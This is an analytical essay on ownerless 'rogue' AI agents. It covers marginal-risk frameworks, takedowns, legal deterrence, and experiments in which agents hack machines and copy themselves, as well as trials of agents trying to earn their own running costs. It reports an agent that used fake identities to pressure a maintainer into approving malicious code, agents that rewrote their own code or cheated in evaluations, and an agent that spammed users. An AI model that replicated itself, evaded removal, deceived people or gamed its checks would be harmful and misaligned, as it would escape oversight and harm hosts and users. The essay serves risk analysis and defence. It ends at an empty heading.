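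Another of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments doesn't apply to rogue releases. They expect organizations to give AI systems power gradually, after trying them in less critical roles, so that badly behaved systems fail early. A rogue releaser can skip those trials. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker likewise doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt AI. They instead base their case for safety from misuse on the balance between attack and defense, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

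Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports a small example of downstream defense from 2026. AISI was testing agents built on closed models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. One agent created fake identities and pressed a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI noticed the activity through its general monitoring of network traffic. Neither defense required changing the model. But AISI was running these agents and could investigate them. An ownerless agent has no operator, so its host would have to notice the activity.

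### What an open model adds

Agents could also run on closed models, and criminals had automated tools long before either kind of model existed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a six-step test of marginal risk, which is how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The middle column of the table summarizes the paper's example of software that finds security flaws, and the last column applies the same steps to ownerless agents, which the paper does not discuss.

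| Step | Software that finds security flaws (2024) | Ownerless agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | A releaser launches an agent that commits fraud or attacks computers |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | Spam programs and malware already run unattended |
| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Fraud checks, spam filters, and hosts that close abusive accounts |
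| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use of open models | Mostly theoretical: an agent can adapt, and no model developer can cut it off |
| 5. Ease of defense | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hosts can remove an agent if they recognize it |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their advantage and invest in using it | How often hosts notice, and how well agents adapt |

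Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for flaw-finding software. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make images of a particular person with few resources, and good defenses seemed hard to build. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

The evidence behind their judgment on cyber risk is now out of date. In AISI's tests, open-weight models completed substantial parts of a simulated attack by themselves. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He takes it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting AI's offensive abilities.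 The marginal risk could still be low if defenders make better use of the same models, but that is an assumption about defenders' behavior.

Adaptability is probably the most important thing that ownerless agents add. Qu and colleagues write that traditional malware is typically built for one purpose and doesn't change, whereas a self-sovereign agent can refine its tactics according to what works. Nobody has measured how much this adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. A rogue release doesn't fit neatly into their categories, because the releaser misuses the agent by deliberately giving up control of it.

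More recent criticism concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If the baseline rises with every release, each new model can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. For example, if each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the previous one, the total rises by 63%.

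GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies' safety standards erode through such small increases. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the problem grows with the number of developers, since each can add its own small increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models and also warns that small increases can add up.

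Tse and colleagues keep the comparison with existing models but recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. They also account for a society's resilience, so a model that is acceptable in one society may be too dangerous in another. For rogue releases, the most useful baseline is a world without capable open-weight models, because the question is whether those models have changed what limits such releases.

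### Whether defenders can keep up

The view that takedowns limit rogue releases depends on people who may be overworked. When Anthropic told software maintainers about flaws its AI had found, several asked it to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the flaws as of a May 22 update, according to Aspen Digital, which concludes that checking and fixing flaws is now harder than finding them.

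Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites in the early years of the internet, before defenses improved. They see the risk as a reason to spend more on resilience, which they think governments have neglected.

Slow patching mainly makes dangerous releases more likely. An agent that sells a lawful service and pays for its computing can keep running without exploiting any security flaws, so better defenses at hospitals, for example, would not shut it down sooner. How long it lasts depends on whether hosts and payment services are willing to remove it.

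The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, raises a more basic objection. It forecasts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start to improve itself and become capable enough to overturn their assumptions about what AI cannot do. If so, today's takedown rates are a poor guide to how long future agents will last. Defenders would presumably have better AI too, but those with little staff or money might be slow to use it.

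### "Prevalence, not existence"

Qu and colleagues say that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread its operations over several providers or countries, and because holding its own funds makes it less dependent on any one institution. Even if both reasons are right, lower prevalence may be all a defender needs.

Suppose people launch 5 agents a day, none of which copies itself, and each lasts 2 days on average. The average number running at any time is the launch rate multiplied by the average lifetime, or 10. If hosts cut the average lifetime to 2 hours, this number falls to about 0.4, even though just as many people launch agents.

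Takedowns can end whole lineages of agents that copy themselves. Suppose a running copy makes a new one every 20 days on average, and hosts remove each copy after 10 days on average. Each copy then leaves half a successor on average, and a single release produces an expected total of two copies, including the original, before the lineage dies out. If hosts take 40 days on average instead, each copy leaves two successors on average. In the simplest mathematical model, half of such lineages still die out by chance, while the others keep growing.

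Hosts therefore need only remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves, rather than find every copy at once. If they can keep that up everywhere, each lineage eventually dies out, and new ones appear only when people make new releases.

This answer is weak because it depends on hosts removing copies everywhere. If one host ignores complaints, copies there may last long enough to replace themselves even if every other host removes them within hours. The argument about multiple providers and countries is strongest in this case. The lineage would survive, but it would depend heavily on that host, and other companies could refuse to deal with it.

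Rarity offers little protection if a single rogue agent can do serious harm before anyone removes it, and Qu and colleagues deny that rarity would make such agents insignificant. Their reply refutes the claim that takedowns prevent such agents completely, but not the claim that takedowns are the main limit on viable releases.

### Whether the law can deter releasers

Qu and colleagues make a similar argument about legal liability. They say deterrence assumes an identifiable owner who remains accountable, but a self-sovereign agent may keep running after its releaser has lost interest or control. They add that legal risk may not deter people who act out of ideology, malice or a wish to experiment, particularly when launching an agent costs little. Regulation would then reduce releases by law-abiding people but not eliminate the rest.

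The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because every rogue release begins with a person who launches an agent. A court could hold that person responsible for the launch even if nobody controls the agent afterwards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them tasks. Finding the releaser is harder because, as Qu and colleagues point out, an agent that has copied and changed itself many times may be difficult to trace back to anyone.

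A low launch cost doesn't weaken the penalty either. In an invented example, a launch that costs $10 and carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine has an expected fine of $500, or 50 times the cost of the launch. Cheap launches attract people with only a mild interest, but those people are also the most likely to be deterred by a modest legal risk. If most willing releasers are curious hobbyists, the law could prevent most launches without stopping committed ideologues.

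Qu and colleagues propose giving an agent a limited form of legal personality, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could shield the people behind it. They also propose letting authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds. This may be difficult if the agent keeps its money in a cryptographic wallet, because whoever has the keys controls the wallet and, they say, nobody can disable it at the level of the payment network. But the agent still has to spend the money somewhere, and authorities can regulate the businesses that accept it.

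### What each position implies for policy

If motive is the main limit, governments have reason to watch people. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman advise intelligence and law enforcement agencies to keep most resources on existing extremist threats, but to reserve some capacity for spotting groups that want to end the world and technologies that would enable more people to do so. That approach may find a cult, but someone who releases an agent out of curiosity may give no warning and would look much like any other user of agents.

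If the releaser's means are the main limit, governments have reason to keep those means scarce. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and build in technical safeguards. She argues that such a regime would be ineffective and damage freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls rely on scarce enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They think restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such restrictions could also draw money and attention away from strengthening infrastructure.

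A few months can still help if defenders use them. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3, whose developer let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and finally published the weights. They also consider filtering hazardous material from training data to be one of the most durable safeguards, because users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. Filtering may work for knowledge about dangerous germs, but it is much less suitable for preventing rogue releases, because an agent keeps itself running with the same general abilities that ordinary customers want, such as fixing software and managing a budget.

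If takedowns are the main limit, the priority is to strengthen hosts, payment services and likely targets. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* supports this general approach because nobody can practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing open models, so policy has to manage the effects. Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can prevent self-sovereign agents, but they also favor measures aimed at an agent's surroundings. They suggest monitoring automated purchases of computing for unusual patterns, making fully automated participation in markets more costly, and checking in sensitive settings whether a user is human.

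Such checks would also affect legitimate agents, which are far more common. Suppose 1 in 100,000 agent accounts has no owner, and a test flags 99% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. The test would flag about 1,000 legitimate accounts for every ownerless one, so a host would need a cheap way to clear the legitimate accounts before closing any that were flagged.

Hosts may also have little reason to look for ownerless agents. An agent that pays its bills brings them revenue, and most of the harm it does is likely to fall on others. Qu and colleagues suggest keeping some liability for those who materially enable or benefit from an agent's deployment, especially if they lack required safeguards. Applying that rule to hosts would give them a financial reason to remove ownerless agents, and a hosting company is usually easier to find than an anonymous releaser.

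## Whether the agent supplies the skill its releaser lacks

An AI model can make up for a person's lack of skill by advising them or by doing the work itself. Someone who only gets advice still has to ask the right questions, carry out the answers and notice when an answer is wrong, while someone whose agent does the work only has to start it. Motive is the main limit on viable releases only if agents can do the work themselves, or if their advice is good enough to make almost anyone an expert.

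In the earlier invented examples, the number of able people had to rise 500-fold to make half of the willing people able, or 25-fold if the willing were mostly hobbyists. Even a 25-fold rise is a lot to expect from advice.

### Novices with an AI adviser

The best measurement of how much AI advice helps novices comes from a biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work through five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of summer 2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and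 all participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI beforehand.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, all far below 25-fold.

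So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the AI would help them.

One likely reason is that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. For one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but was about equally likely to request the right ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced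 that AI would have helped.

AISI found a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those who used only the internet. Carrying out a protocol, unlike writing one, takes steady hands and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show technique and what healthy cells look like.

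A rogue release takes no manual skill, because the plan, the program and the repairs are all text, which a computer carries out exactly as written. Advice might therefore help a releaser more than it helped the novices in the laboratory. An agent that acts alone helps more than advice does, because it reads the error messages and tries again without the releaser having to understand them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case, or the effect of models with more tools built around them.

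### Agents that copy themselves

Researchers have tested what agents can do alone partly by telling them to copy themselves onto another machine. An agent can be launched without this ability but may need it to keep running, since a host can shut down a lone copy by closing one account. The task is also fairly representative of the upkeep an ownerless agent has to do, such as moving files, installing software and checking that the software runs.

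Palisade Research ran one such test over 1,000 times for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. To succeed, an agent had to break into a second machine, move a complete open-weight model and its agent framework there, and get the copy to answer requests, with no human help after the instruction. Closed models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

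| Model | Runs | Took full control of the machine | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Smaller open-weight model | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Larger open-weight model | 47 | 64% | 19% |

The best of the open-weight models was small enough to run on one rented graphics processor (GPU). It made a working copy in 16 of 48 runs, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 47%. It refused in 11 of the other runs. Leaving out those refusals makes sense because a releaser can remove a downloaded model's training to refuse.

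Anthropic's closed models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. OpenAI's went from 0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.4, released the following March. Nearly all of the gain in the Claude models came from the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took control of these easy targets every time but almost never finished, because it lacked the routine system administration skills needed to move large files and get a model to run.

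The novices in the laboratory trial had Claude Opus 4 and, for the last weeks, GPT-5. These models scored 6% and 0% respectively on the copying test, so an agent acting alone would also have done poorly in the summer of 2025. The trial's disappointing result for advice may be out of date because it came from these older models. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on this task, as they did in AISI's cyber tests, a downloadable model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 should have appeared between June and September 2026.

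Palisade also gave the smaller open-weight model one instruction on one machine. The agent copied itself to a second machine, and each new copy made the next until there were three. The three new machines were in different countries, and each had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and Palisade stopped it while the last copy was still working.

One completed chain doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. If each copy had a 33% chance of working, three in a row would all work on the first try about 4% of the time. Palisade tested the larger open-weight model separately against each of three successive targets, and it succeeded 19% of the time against the first, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. But low success rates per attempt are weak protection if an agent can keep trying. An agent that succeeds one time in three has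 about an 87% chance of at least one success in five tries, provided that the attempts are independent and a failure doesn't prevent another try.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. Palisade planted a single, simple weakness in each, added no defenses, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agent's instruction specified which machine to attack. That machine also needed a GPU with enough memory, which few machines on the internet have. Palisade thinks finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

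A releaser who pays for his agent's machines can skip the search and the break-in, so only the copying step is relevant to him. Palisade cites a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an older open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had access to the target from the start.

AISI has measured the same ability through separate tasks, such as buying computing from a cloud company and passing the identity checks of financial services. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. When AISI published these figures in December 2025, it judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in order and undetected. Its blog listed no newer replication results as of late October 2026.

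The models in AISI's tests did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping their access to it. *RepliBench*, the 2025 paper that introduced the tasks, had likewise found that models struggled to set up lasting deployments, which an ownerless agent depends on most. Palisade's newer results suggest that models have since become much better at copying themselves, but its test ended as soon as the copy answered, so it provides little evidence about whether the copy would still be running a month later.

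*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the *RepliBench* results with those of Pan and colleagues and finds that they support opposite conclusions. It concludes that the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial". Palisade narrowed that gap by joining the steps into one run without human help, partly because it had removed most of the realistic constraints.

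### Software written by specialists

Palisade used general-purpose agent frameworks and did not tune them for the task. A second experiment shows how much a weaker model can do when specialists write the software around it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, each time for seven days without intervening. Every computer had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defenses.

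On average, the worm took over 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow compared with older worms, which replay a fixed attack.

The agent ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. On long tasks, such models lose track of what they have found, repeat failed approaches and write faulty code. Guan and five colleagues wrote software to make up for these weaknesses, mainly by giving the model missing information when it needed it. This included information about flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. With it, the agent succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

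Across the whole network, 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent found the weakness and chose a suitable approach but got the code wrong. Because other copies tried again after failed attempts, the agent captured 70% of the network.

The agent also kept making mistakes when copying itself, so the researchers wrote tools to do most of that job. With the tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, a rate that reflects the researchers' skill as well as its own.

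In the main runs, the copies did not have to set up a model on the machines they captured, which is a demanding part of the work. They used a shared pool of GPUs instead, so that several experiments could run at once on limited hardware. Guan and colleagues tested the setup step separately, on machines to which the agent already had full access. The agent succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for ordinary copying to the same machines. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the extra engineering needed to run a model, and expect better software to remove much of it.

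Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the supporting software, not the model's raw ability, is "the binding constraint". In the sense used here, that is too strong, because it implies that a better model would change little. In Palisade's test, successive Claude models improved from 6% to 81% while running with identical software. Both results can hold if good software and good models can partly substitute for each other.

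AISI's data support the same conclusion. In late 2024, the best agent software from outside developers raised success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40% over the best model with only basic software. For a long time, a new model with basic software performed worse than the previous generation's model running the best software. The advantage from better software has shrunk more recently, but AISI cannot tell whether the models have absorbed the skill or the problems have become too easy.

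Better software around a model also saves money. AISI spent two weeks improving this software for one model on cyber tasks. The best version reached the same score as an unoptimized one with about 13% as much text from the model. At a fixed price per word, a skilled releaser's money would last nearly eight times as long as a beginner's.

### Whether publishing the software would spread the skill

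Suppose that only 2 of 100 willing people can write the software for a viable release, and that each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. There is an 81% chance that neither publishes it, and a 19% chance that at least one does and all 100 can use it. These numbers are invented, but a shortage of skill could end abruptly in this way, and counting experts beforehand would probably give little warning.

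Guan and colleagues have therefore withheld their software. They plan to publish the test network and let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm. Withholding the software keeps the expertise scarce only if others cannot rebuild it from public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this in biology, where some developers release only part of the information about their AI tools. AISI notes that if coding agents can re-create such a tool, keeping it closed may not prevent its misuse. The same reasoning applies to agent software, because its builders must describe it well enough for other scientists to believe their results.

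Even published software would not contain everything its builders know. The worm worked on a network without defenders, and adapting it to a defended one would take more of the skill that went into building it. Someone would also have to keep its stock of published flaws up to date. Defenders could study the software too. The worm left recognizable traces because its builders did not try to hide it, so every copy would presumably leave the same traces. Guan and colleagues warn, though, that a future attacker could direct an agent's reasoning toward avoiding detection.

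A beginner also has to pick the right program. The novices in the laboratory could not reliably tell good advice from bad, and someone who can't write agent software may be no better at telling a working package from a broken one, or from one that steals his money. The reviews and reputations that buyers of ordinary software rely on would be harder to find for attack software that people publish anonymously.

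These difficulties mostly concern dangerous releases. A rogue agent that sells illustrations needs the same software as any agent with an owner. Owners want agents that restart after a crash, keep good records and stay within a budget, so developers will keep improving and publishing such software. Someone releasing a harmless rogue agent can then use it without anyone having shared a dangerous secret. The claim that skill no longer limits releases is therefore much stronger for harmless agents than for those meant to attack computers.

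### What the releaser still has to do

Specialists launched all the agents in these experiments, and the novices in the laboratory trial had to do the work themselves, so the results don't directly measure how long a novice's agent would last. They do indicate which parts of the work the specialists didn't leave to the agents.

Palisade's researchers chose a task they knew was possible, and gave their agents a definite goal and a target with a known weakness. They also tried 22 versions of the instruction, and split the job between two agents for the open-weight models because a single agent was liable to run out of room for its notes. A releaser has to choose something an agent can keep doing for months, without knowing whether it will work at all. He can ask a model for a plan, but, like the novices in the laboratory, he can't judge its advice.

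Building the supporting software is the part of the work most likely to stop needing a person. The software is needed only to make up for models' weaknesses, and both the Claude results and AISI's data suggest that newer models need less of it. Coding agents can also write more of it. For now, a beginner with a small open-weight model and a general-purpose framework gets a result closer to Palisade's 33% on an easy target than to what Guan's team achieved. He also may not know what to change after a failure.

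Noticing failure is harder to delegate to the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 started its copy in 26 of 37 runs, but only 6 of those copies ever answered a request. Palisade knew which ones had failed because it checked. Because their agent sometimes rewrote its own code, Guan and colleagues had a separate system examine the machines directly instead of relying on the agent's records. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to doubt an agent's claim that it has succeeded. A releaser who has given up control of an agent can no longer check.

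Software can take over some of this checking. The worm's software, for example, confirmed that the agent had completed one stage before letting it begin the next, but its developers had to know in advance what success at each stage would look like. Such checks can restart a crashed program or catch a copy that doesn't respond, but they would not detect that an agent is running perfectly while offering a service nobody wants to buy.

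## Whether a released agent can pay for itself

Even an agent that runs perfectly stops when its money runs out, and earning a little only delays this. To keep running without its releaser's money, it has to earn at least as much as it spends or find someone else to pay.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

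R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the expected revenue, the average over the good and bad weeks the agent might have. The right-hand side adds up five costs over the same period:

- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the model. An agent pays it every time it wakes up, even if it finds nothing to do.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and paid online services.
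- C_cloud is the rent for a server and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transactions. Qu and colleagues mean cryptocurrency fees, but an agent that sells through an online shop would also pay the shop's commission.
- C_retry is the cost of failures, such as the model use that goes into a job the client then rejects.

If an agent earns less than it spends, the number of days it can run is its reserve divided by its daily shortfall. An agent with $600 that costs $15 a day and earns nothing lasts 40 days. If it earns $5 a day, it lasts 60 days, and if it earns $14, it lasts 600. Doubling the reserve the releaser provides doubles each of these times, but at constant prices the agent must earn $15 a day to remove the limit.

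Failures matter most when clients pay only for work they accept. An agent that spends $10 on each attempt and succeeds one time in five has to charge $50 per accepted job to cover its costs.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and that researchers lack good tests that measure income and costs together. Most of the evidence comes from small trials reported by the agents' owners.

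### The agent called Sami

In 2026 a story spread that a Japanese team had given six AI agents $600 each and then abandoned them. In the story, five ran out of money, but one, called Sami, supported itself for months. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated this version but warned that it came from a single thread on X.

The team's own paper contradicts that claim. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the six agents earned enough to keep going on its $600. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The researchers did not direct the agents' daily behavior, but they also created accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for.

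The usual figures for Sami's finances come from samiopenlife, a blog in the agent's name. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* puts the running cost at $30 a day and average income at about $0.63 a day. But the $2,370 is just 79 times $30, and other posts give different figures. *What $15 a Day Buys You* gives a cost of $15 a day and a total of $870 after 58 days, while *The paper got rejected. Here is what it cost* (2026) already gives $2,370 on day 75. If Sami used up its $600 and then its full allowance, it had spent about $1,140 by mid-June, so its cost was probably closer to $15 a day than to $30.

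The $50 is doubtful too. Sami earned it in its second week by building a bot for someone the blog calls an early client. But Masumori and colleagues count a $5 book sale in mid-June as the first income any of the agents earned outside tasks the researchers had assigned, so the $50 job probably came through the project. According to sami openlife's *Day 6*, Sami had also joined a company called Their Inc. in its first week. The paper's first author belongs to that company.

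Sami's later sales were real but small. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that it had made six sales of $5 each by 2 August, three of them to the same reader. That is $30 in seven weeks, or about $0.61 a day. Running the agent for those seven weeks at $15 a day would have cost $735.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents themselves, which were good at solving problems that people gave them but much worse at finding work that would keep them running. Sami also wasted money at first because a timer woke it every five minutes, and dozens of wake-ups a night used up most of its daily budget. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval.

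The other reason was external. Websites require phone numbers and tests that assume a human user. Sami's blog reports that within about 40 days, two publishing platforms closed its accounts, a job market rejected all its bids, and two other channels earned nothing. When a platform closes a sales account, the agent keeps running but loses its income. Platforms therefore cause part of the apparent shortage of money, as the takedown position would predict.

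### Other agents in business

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a shorter trial with a stronger model. The agent, called Saul, ran on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave it a working iPhone app, a computer, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. Saul brought in no new revenue, and the app's users rose from 61 to 66.

The headline figure is a loss of $447, but Saul's balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. That is exactly the price of a campaign Saul set up with a service that pays people to test apps. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of the model, which processed about 321 million tokens, or fragments of text, during the day. Bottleneck Labs let Saul use the model without limit, so that cost would not have come out of Saul's balance. If Saul had paid for its model use at that rate, its $350 would have lasted about a day.

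Saul was good at programming but bad at selling. Bot checks and login errors kept it off forums and advertising platforms. It then sent users many unwanted emails and designed the testing campaign so that testers had an incentive to buy the app. Over the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally gave the app away. It also had help from a person, the founder of a patients' forum, who agreed to post about the app when the site's bot check blocked Saul.

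One day is too short to test a business fairly, and the deadline may have encouraged Saul's worst decisions. Some of its problems also came from faults in the set-up, such as a broken payment card service and a crash that froze the computer for three hours, though an ownerless agent would run into faults too.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a trial meant to last 60 days. Its agent has $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue, mainly from selling a $39 guide to running agents. At the end of the second day it had earned nothing and still had the whole $100, but two days is far too early to judge the outcome. The agent had run several times by then, so somebody must have been paying for the model from outside the $100 budget. A profit on paper may therefore not meet the break-even condition. According to the log, another AI-run business selling similar products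 had no revenue after about 200 days.

Several owners have posted small successes. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (2026), *I am an autonomous AI agent* and *The $200/Month CEO* each report less than $60 after four to ten weeks, and Operation Talon reports a single sale in *Day 10*. The most successful agent, Earendel in *I gave my AI agent $50*, earned enough in a week to buy its own computer.

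| Trial | Period | Income | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sami, first period | 79 days | $50 | $0.63 |
| Sami, book sales | 7 weeks | $30 | $0.61 |
| *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* | 41 days | $6.74 | $0.16 |
| *I am an autonomous AI agent* | 10 weeks | $54 | $0.77 |
| *The $200/Month CEO* | 27 days | $19 | $0.70 |
| Operation Talon | 10 days | $29 | $2.90 |
| Earendel | 7 days | $880 | $126 |

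Earendel's website displayed its revenue live as it earned money toward the computer. The 26 buyers paid an average of $34 for a product that started at $12, so some probably paid to support the experiment rather than because they wanted the product. One week of sales is also weak evidence about the months that followed.

Most of these agents sold guides to running an agent, or essays about being one. Their customers were people curious about AI agents, and each agent gets a smaller share of that interest as more agents compete for it. Alexandrov's *How Our AI Agent Generated €76K in Revenue in 49 Days* reports much higher revenue, but from a company run by people. The company sells a €549 computer, and its agent does much of the marketing.

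None of these trials documents an agent that covered its full costs for months without people's help. The closest to an exception is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which a BBC article cited by Qu and colleagues called a crypto millionaire. An agent with $1 million could pay Sami's $15 a day for more than 180 years, so one windfall could replace a steady income. But most agents of this type depend on issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. Qu and colleagues consider that fragile because a platform can change its rules.

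### How much freelance work agents can do

Small online shops may be a poor choice of business for agents. The Remote Labor Index instead measures how much paid work agents could do if somebody gave it to them. It uses 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, animations and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth about $633 and took a person 29 hours, although half were worth $200 or less. Human judges compare each agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they decide a reasonable client would accept its version.

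When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The top score is now 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) gives the earlier figure of 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise. Agents could spend up to $30 per project in the original tests, while in the latest tests most models could spend up to $50 and Fable 5 up to $150. The newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticized each draft.

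A rough comparison of these scores with the break-even condition assumes that an agent attempts every project, is paid the average price for each success, and is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

| Agent | Score | Expected income per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
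| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

On these assumptions, the newer agents are close to break-even. They may already earn more than they spend, because the last column gives the most an agent could spend, and the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. But if successes are concentrated among cheaper projects, income falls sharply. At $200 a project, Fable 5 would earn an expected $32.

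An agent could also do better by choosing its jobs. Qu and colleagues argue that profits in one narrow field, or only some of the time, would be enough. But to choose well, the agent has to know which of its work a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to assess this, and it passed 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6%. An agent that relied on similar judgment would spend money on many jobs that its clients refused to pay for.

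The index also leaves out much of what Sami and Saul failed at. Every agent receives a complete brief and the necessary files without having to find a client or outbid anyone, and Scale Labs excluded projects that require direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. Together, the index and the trials suggest that agents now find it harder to get orders than to do some of the work.

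### When running costs fall

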